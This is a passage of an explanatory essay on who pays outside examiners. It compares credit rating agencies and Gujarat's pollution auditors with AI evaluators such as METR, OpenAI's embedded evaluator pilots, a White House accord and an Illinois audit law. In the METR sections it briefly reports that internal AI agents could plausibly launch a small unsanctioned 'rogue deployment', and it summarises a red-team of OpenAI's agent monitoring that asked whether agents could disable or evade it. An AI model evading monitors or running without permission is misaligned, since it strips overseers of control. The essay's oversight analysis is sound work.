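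The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this increase cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which would save $500,000 a year on a $500 million bond. S&P's standard fee in 2008 was at most 0.0425% for most bonds, or $212,500 for a bond of this size, so the saving would cover the fee in about five months.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying, or issuers may have given it more information once they became clients. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that, after issuers began paying, the agencies they paid became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors.

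But close ties can also make a rater generous. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, yet did not default less often, as they should have if the agency had simply learned that they were safer borrowers. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

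### More raters and shopping for ratings

Becker and Milbourn found that more competition among rating agencies was associated with worse ratings, although politicians often proposed it as the cure for bad ones. They studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency, whose share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch gained more share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bonds' market prices and predicted default less well.

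In one calculation by Becker and Milbourn, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade in industries where Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Fitch didn't grow at random, so something else about those industries could explain part of the result, but Becker and Milbourn checked several alternative explanations and found little support for them.

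They think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a scandal. A new rival reduces those future profits, which lowers L in the auditing example. The effect may depend on the market, since a study they cite found that insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency entered.

Competition can also let issuers shop for ratings by choosing the agency they expect to be most favourable. This was difficult with ordinary corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. A company therefore couldn't hide a bad rating from investors by refusing to pay for it.

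Issuers had more control over structured products, which banks built from large pools of mortgages or other loans. An outside agency couldn't rate one from public accounts, so an issuer could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Some issuers also learned how an agency's model worked and designed securities to get the rating they wanted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) describes.

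Shopping for ratings can produce bad ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of wrongly giving a risky security a top rating, independently of the others. An issuer that must accept one agency chosen at random gets an undeserved top rating 20% of the time. An issuer that can see all three opinions and publish the best gets one 49% of the time. If the issuer needs top ratings from two of the three, the figure falls to about 10%.

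Issuers of mortgage securities also shopped among rating agencies for cheaper terms. They could earn a top rating by adding credit enhancement, a cushion such as extra loans to absorb the first losses. A smaller cushion left them more profit. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that issuers chose agencies by the "lowest credit enhancement needed for the highest rating".

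Private issuers reportedly sold $126 billion of mortgage securities in 2000 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2006. By early 2007, structured products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue. A study summarised by Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about the types of security that earned them the most. When house prices fell, the agencies cut many AAA ratings to below investment grade, and the losses helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

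The agencies' mistakes had other causes besides payment by issuers. The agencies had little data from periods of falling house prices, and many respected forecasters shared their belief that prices would keep rising. Mortgage fraud also corrupted the information the agencies received. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistakes. A second opinion would not have helped much if all the agencies relied on the same wrong forecast.

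### Why regulators made good ratings more valuable

From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, used ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against the bonds they owned. Other regulators set similar rules for banks and insurers, and many pension funds could buy only investment-grade bonds. A small improvement in a bond's rating could therefore allow many more investors to buy it. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that ratings could have large effects under such rules even if they conveyed no information about risk.

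These rules made issuers willing to pay more for a favourable rating, which raises R in the auditing example. They could also make investors want inflated ratings. An insurer that wants higher interest income benefits if an agency upgrades a risky bond, because it can then hold less capital against the bond.

Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found signs of a conflict of interest at Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charged investors and tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Changing who pays doesn't remove the pressure on an agency if the new customer wants the same answer as the old one.

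### The plan to assign raters

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Most have reportedly done so. But regulators seem to find it hard to give up a judgment that is already available, since the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to companies in 2020 again depended on an investment-grade rating from a major agency.

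The Act also gave the SEC an office to supervise the agencies and the power to revoke their registration. Agencies must disclose their methods, and at least half of their directors must be independent. Posner (2014) reported that the SEC took four years to adopt some of the main rules, which passed by three votes to two. In 2024 SEC staff were still finding agencies that had not dealt properly with conflicts of interest.

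Another part of the Act would have made it easier to sue the agencies over ratings that appeared in official sale documents. The three largest agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in these documents, which threatened to halt sales of new mortgage securities and similar products. The SEC then waived the requirement to include the ratings. Congress could not impose this liability on the agencies because the market depended on them too much.

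Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, wanted to go further and have an independent body choose which agency would first rate each structured product. Issuers would have lost that choice, as factories did in Gujarat. The Senate passed the plan in May 2010, but the final law required the SEC to study it first. The US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020) then requires an assignment system only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so the SEC can decide not to create one.

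SEC staff delivered their study in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, they compared assignment with two other options and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held it in May 2013. That July, Franken told the Senate that conflicts of interest had contributed "mightily" to the crisis (*Credit Rating Agencies*, 2013). The SEC never proposed an assignment rule. The provision was still in the US Code in April 2026, so the SEC could still use it.

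The staff's main practical concern was that an issuer could accept the assigned agency's rating and then pay other agencies for more favourable ones. The SEC could have narrowed this gap by requiring issuers to show the assigned rating prominently, so that investors could ask why the others were higher.

The Structured Finance Association (2021), which represents the securitisation industry, argued that assignment would replace one conflict with another, give a quasi-government board too much influence over borrowing costs and lower the quality of service. Its members benefit from the present system, but the last objection is fair, because an agency that gets work whatever its record has little reason to improve. In Gujarat, rechecks and accuracy bonuses dealt with that problem.

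Credit ratings are much harder to recheck than pollution readings. An engineer can repeat a reading ten days later, but it may take 20 years to learn whether a bond is repaid. A second agency can redo the analysis sooner, though it may make the same mistakes. AI evaluations fall in between, since another team can quickly repeat a test of whether a safeguard fails but can't quickly confirm a prediction that a model will be safe in use.

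Reform was also politically easier in Gujarat, where regulators, auditors and factories all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. In the United States, issuers and rating agencies were still making good money from the existing system, and many of them defended it.

### The defence of client payment

The usual defence of letting clients pay their raters is that a rater with a bad reputation will lose business. Moody's and S&P have both said that reputation matters more to them than revenue. Some evidence supports this defence. Researchers cited by Becker and Milbourn found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at the two agencies between 1997 and 2002, and corporate bond ratings reportedly avoided the worst problems of the 2008 crisis.

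When customers choose their auditors, they decide which reputations bring in business. In Gujarat, a factory that wanted a clean report had reason to hire an auditor known for leniency. Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, so some factories may have wanted honest readings, but there were too few of them to keep the system honest.

Damage to an agency's reputation also comes slowly. An agency that can earn several years' profits before anyone discovers its mistakes may decide that the profits are worth the damage. This risk was especially high with mortgage securities because they were new, complex and very profitable.

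Another argument is that when issuers pay, raters get more information and everyone can see the ratings for free. The 2014 finding on default predictions supports this, and agencies paid by investors would have to restrict access to their ratings to make money. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) adds that even in the crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones.

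A rating with legal consequences needs to do more than rank securities correctly by risk. If 5% of AAA securities and 20% of BBB securities defaulted (invented figures), the ratings would be in the right order. But an insurer that held almost no capital against AAA securities, because the rules treat them as nearly riskless, could still go bankrupt.

Expertise is a better reason to let an examiner keep the same client for a while. A financial auditor may need months to learn a large company's books, and a new random assignment every year would waste that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would still keep the company from choosing its auditor.

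Defenders also say that an examiner hired and paid by the client can start quickly, whereas a public body might keep the client waiting. Gujarat offers only indirect evidence about delays. More auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, and factories under it filed reports about as often as other factories did. But those audits were fairly standard, and assigning someone to examine an unusual product at short notice would be harder. A public body could keep a list of qualified examiners with agreed fees and pick one at random when a company applies, so the company would not have to wait for officials to negotiate a contract.

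## Private AI evaluators and the new market for outside audits

Factories in Gujarat paid the auditors who checked them, and bond issuers still pay the agencies that rate their bonds. METR, the best-known private AI evaluator, refuses money from developers but needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Commercial firms that charge developers are now entering the field because a White House accord and an Illinois law call for outside audits.

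### Who pays METR

METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It depends on donations from foundations such as Pew and Packard, from wealthy individuals and from UK AISI. A contract to advise the EU's AI Office brings in a small part of its income. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's budget for the year.

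METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder once said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. The current rule is stricter, which is an improvement because half is a large share.

Some of METR's donors still have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. There is no public sign that either has tried to influence a report, and in March 2026 METR disclosed several weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

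Developers do give METR free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens" and which can be worth a lot. UK AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for its simulated network attack. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full budget would cost $1,000, and ten such attempts at each of 30 similar tests would cost $300,000. METR could now pay that from its donations, but a small university group couldn't. The gift would be less worrying if developers offered the same allowance to every qualified evaluator, so that nobody had to stay friendly to keep it.

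### What METR gave up for access

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see private information about how staff monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without any human's knowledge or permission, but that they could not make it hard to stop.

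METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the terms of its agreements with AI companies. No company could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

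Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also have left the pilot without the public knowing. If five companies joined such an exercise and one left after a bad result, readers would see four acceptable results and think better of the industry than they should. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Careful writers leave out weak claims, but readers can't tell whether METR would have left out an equally weak compliment. The missing comparisons are probably a bigger loss, since a customer or insurer choosing between developers would want them most.

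The terms also vary from one job to the next. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's October review of part of its risk report.

### Four teams inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted access during development for itself, but the argument is sound. A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and the model can cause harm in that time.

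Anthropic promised in September to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On November 16, OpenAI named its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and will publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms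 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI had to approve each person Transluce sent, and it decides whether to grant their requests for extra access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests.

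The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because access to those models is the main reason for an evaluator to work inside a developer. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will see them.

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, that it expected to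 deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to employees it had not yet approved.

Altman probably promised more than a careful company should give. Attackers can target an evaluator's computers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. It makes sense for OpenAI to control who reads its source code, but it is less clear why it needs a complete ban on publishing results about internal models when it can already ask evaluators to remove secrets from their reports.

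Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may still be valuable, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

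METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer. From July 21 to August 11, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

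They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page report. METR published a shorter account on October 22, ten weeks after the visit ended. Security researchers often delay publication so that a company can fix a flaw before attackers hear about it.

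OpenAI told METR it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the visit, and the review covered only the version in use up to July 21. The company wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its most capable models.

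An outside evaluator reported faults in the system, but the public has only the company's word that it fixed them. A second assessment could show whether it did, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again. METR needs that agreement, whereas the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat didn't need an invitation.

METR also relied on OpenAI's goodwill when it investigated an incident involving the company's agents. The original plan gave METR two days on the premises. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice because the first data were too limited, according to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The company deserves credit for the return visits, but METR could not have insisted on them.

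### Staff who change sides

Many evaluators used to work for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, as did Jade Leung of UK AISI. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for AI audits. Former employees know how a laboratory works and where its staff tend to cut corners, but they may also have friends or grudges there, or own shares in the company.

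Staff also leave evaluators for developers, which pay far more. Barnes wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. The higher pay also makes it more tempting for evaluators' staff to go easy on a developer they might later work for.

OpenAI's rules for its four pilots include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Departing employees would find even a long ban on joining developers easier to accept if the evaluator paid them during it. If ten employees earning $300,000 a year left METR, paying each of them for six months would cost $1.5 million, or about 2% of the money METR recently raised. The ban would cost less if it covered only developers whose models the employee had recently examined.

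### The accord and the Illinois law

METR used to insist that it was not an auditor, stating in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. No one was required to have an audit then. Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will soon require outside audits.

President Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a developer should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

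On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, but Stan points out that they set no date for the auditor to finish. A developer could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The Illinois law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law also forbids financial ties between auditor and developer apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*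 adds that the auditor must get the materials it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
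| Subject | Whether internal controls work | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework |
| Who qualifies | Not defined | Someone with demonstrated competence |
| Meaning of "independent" | Not defined | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the developer's board | The public sees a summary |

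Illinois's definition is much better, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year, as factories could in Gujarat. It's also unclear whether free computing would count as a financial interest. An offer to buy the auditor might not count until the sale went through, even though an auditor hoping to be bought for $5 billion would have a strong reason to please the buyer.

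What the audit covers matters as much as the auditor's independence. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the plans developers write for managing severe risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls for compliance. A developer that promises "appropriate testing" will pass this audit more easily than one that promises a month of outside testing before every release. The law could therefore encourage vaguer promises, and a clean report would not mean that a model was safe.

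On paper, the accord's focus on whether controls work is an improvement, because controls that a developer follows perfectly may still fail. But the accord lets each company decide who is qualified to judge whether its controls work.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, complains that the accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai also warns about firms that audit controls they helped to design, and about narrow reports that customers mistake for a general endorsement.

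Another auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), saying openly that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them.

Both auditors have a commercial interest. If the companies adopted strict accreditation rules, established assurance firms would probably meet them sooner than a new research group would. But the gap the auditors describe is real, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord, and undercutting was also a problem in Gujarat.

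Deciding what expertise to require is harder, because the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different trades. An assurance firm can check whether staff followed a procedure and kept records of it, while METR can check whether a model gets around the procedure. Desai accepts that neither skill is enough for the whole job. A joint team would be the obvious answer, provided each report said which part each member had examined.

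### Five proposals

Several people and organisations have proposed more demanding systems.

- The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to developers.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nearly all American brokers must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them under the SEC's supervision.
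- Supporters of licensed verifiers want governments to set safety goals and license private organisations to enforce them. Each developer would have to hire one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.
- AVERI wants common standards for how deep an audit goes and who may perform it.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training.

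The clearinghouse would do most to stop developers from shopping for evaluators, because a neutral body would match auditors to audits. A FINRA-style body could do much the same by sending its own examiners, since brokers can't choose who inspects them. Licensed verifiers would compete for business from developers, as Moody's and Fitch compete for business from bond issuers. A government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients caused too much harm, but that would be a slow remedy for rare and severe accidents. Brundage and colleagues, who set out AVERI's approach, would limit shopping through standard contract terms and would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

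Payment is the weak point of most of these plans. The federation would pay auditors from a pool of industry fees, as in the Gujarat experiment, but developers could choose whether to join. A developer that expected a bad report would stay out unless customers or insurers insisted. FINRA also relies on its members' fees, but it has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk upsetting one of them. If the accord's six companies shared the cost of an AI body equally, the departure of two would cut its budget by a third. Such a body would need compulsory membership far more than FINRA does. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but don't choose one.

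AVERI has the most detailed plan for auditors' access, with four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is about the best that evaluators do now. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. Only level 4 would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4. A customer who reads "level 1" on a report would at least know that the auditor had relied a good deal on the company's word.

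AVERI has also piloted a method with Google DeepMind that let an evaluator test a model without showing Google its prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments. The method protects the test but doesn't oblige a developer to allow one. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside laboratories would make that a legal obligation. OpenAI can shorten or end its current pilots when their terms run out.

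A body that copied FINRA exactly would tell the public very little, because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records but normally keeps its examination reports on individual firms private. The public would learn about a developer only after the body had punished it, which is less than METR tells them now. AVERI wants every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, with a full version for the board and sometimes for regulators. It also wants reports to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, so that a developer couldn't advertise last year's audit of a model it has since changed.

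Discipline has to cover developers and auditors separately. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and an expelled broker can no longer sell to the public, but an AI developer expelled from a voluntary association would lose only some of its reputation. Amodei's plan is stronger than a voluntary association because the government could stop the training itself. He also suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, which would give evaluators some time to work.

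Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could discipline auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect financial auditors. Such a body needs protection too, as the board's history shows. The SEC removed one of its chairs in 2021, under President Biden, and asked another to resign in 2025, under President Trump.

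The federation's clearinghouse would face the same danger. Its paper argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the testing under government oversight. That division of work is reasonable, but an official who can withdraw an auditor's accreditation has nearly as much influence as one who can edit a report. Congress could reduce the danger by having the clearinghouse assign auditors by lot and by allowing accreditation to be withdrawn only on written grounds that a court can review.

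### Capture, cost and staff

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). He was accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would suit itself. The charge deserves an answer because a large developer can afford auditors and delays that might ruin a smaller one, and a compulsory wait could help keep today's leaders in front. The heads of several leading developers had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support might mean that the danger is serious or that the rules would suit all of them.

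Anthropic would also give up a lot. It would have to admit evaluators it might not choose, and it would give a government that shut down its two best models in June the power to stop its training as well. Capture is more likely to happen through details such as who writes the tests and who picks the auditors. Sacks's objection therefore applies more to an industry-run standards body than to a clearinghouse that assigns auditors at random. Sacks isn't a neutral judge either, since he comes from venture capital, which funds many of Anthropic's would-be competitors.

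The cost to small developers depends mostly on where the law sets its threshold. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company that just reaches the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but 40% from a start-up with $5 million. Illinois exempts small developers, but they could still face the cost if large customers began to demand audits from every supplier. Desai warns that expensive assessments would leave gaps in the market. Cheaper audits for less capable models would help, and AVERI's assurance levels already allow for audits of different depths. The exemption also carries a risk, because a small company could one day train a dangerous model.

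The shortage of qualified people is a more immediate problem. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, which is equivalent to two full-time staff for a year. The same project at each of the six companies would need 12 full-time staff, or 48 if each company released four major models a year and every model needed its own project. That seems feasible in a field with a few hundred staff, but full audits would need more people, because Apollo is looking at only one kind of risk. They would also need specialists in biology, hacking and information security, and some of the best people would have to stand aside because they had recently worked for the developer.

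An audit requirement could attract more people by offering steady work, and accounting firms could handle the parts of an audit that need no knowledge of AI models. But it takes years to train a good evaluator. Developers covered by the Illinois law have until 2028 to find one, while the six companies that signed the accord have less than four weeks.
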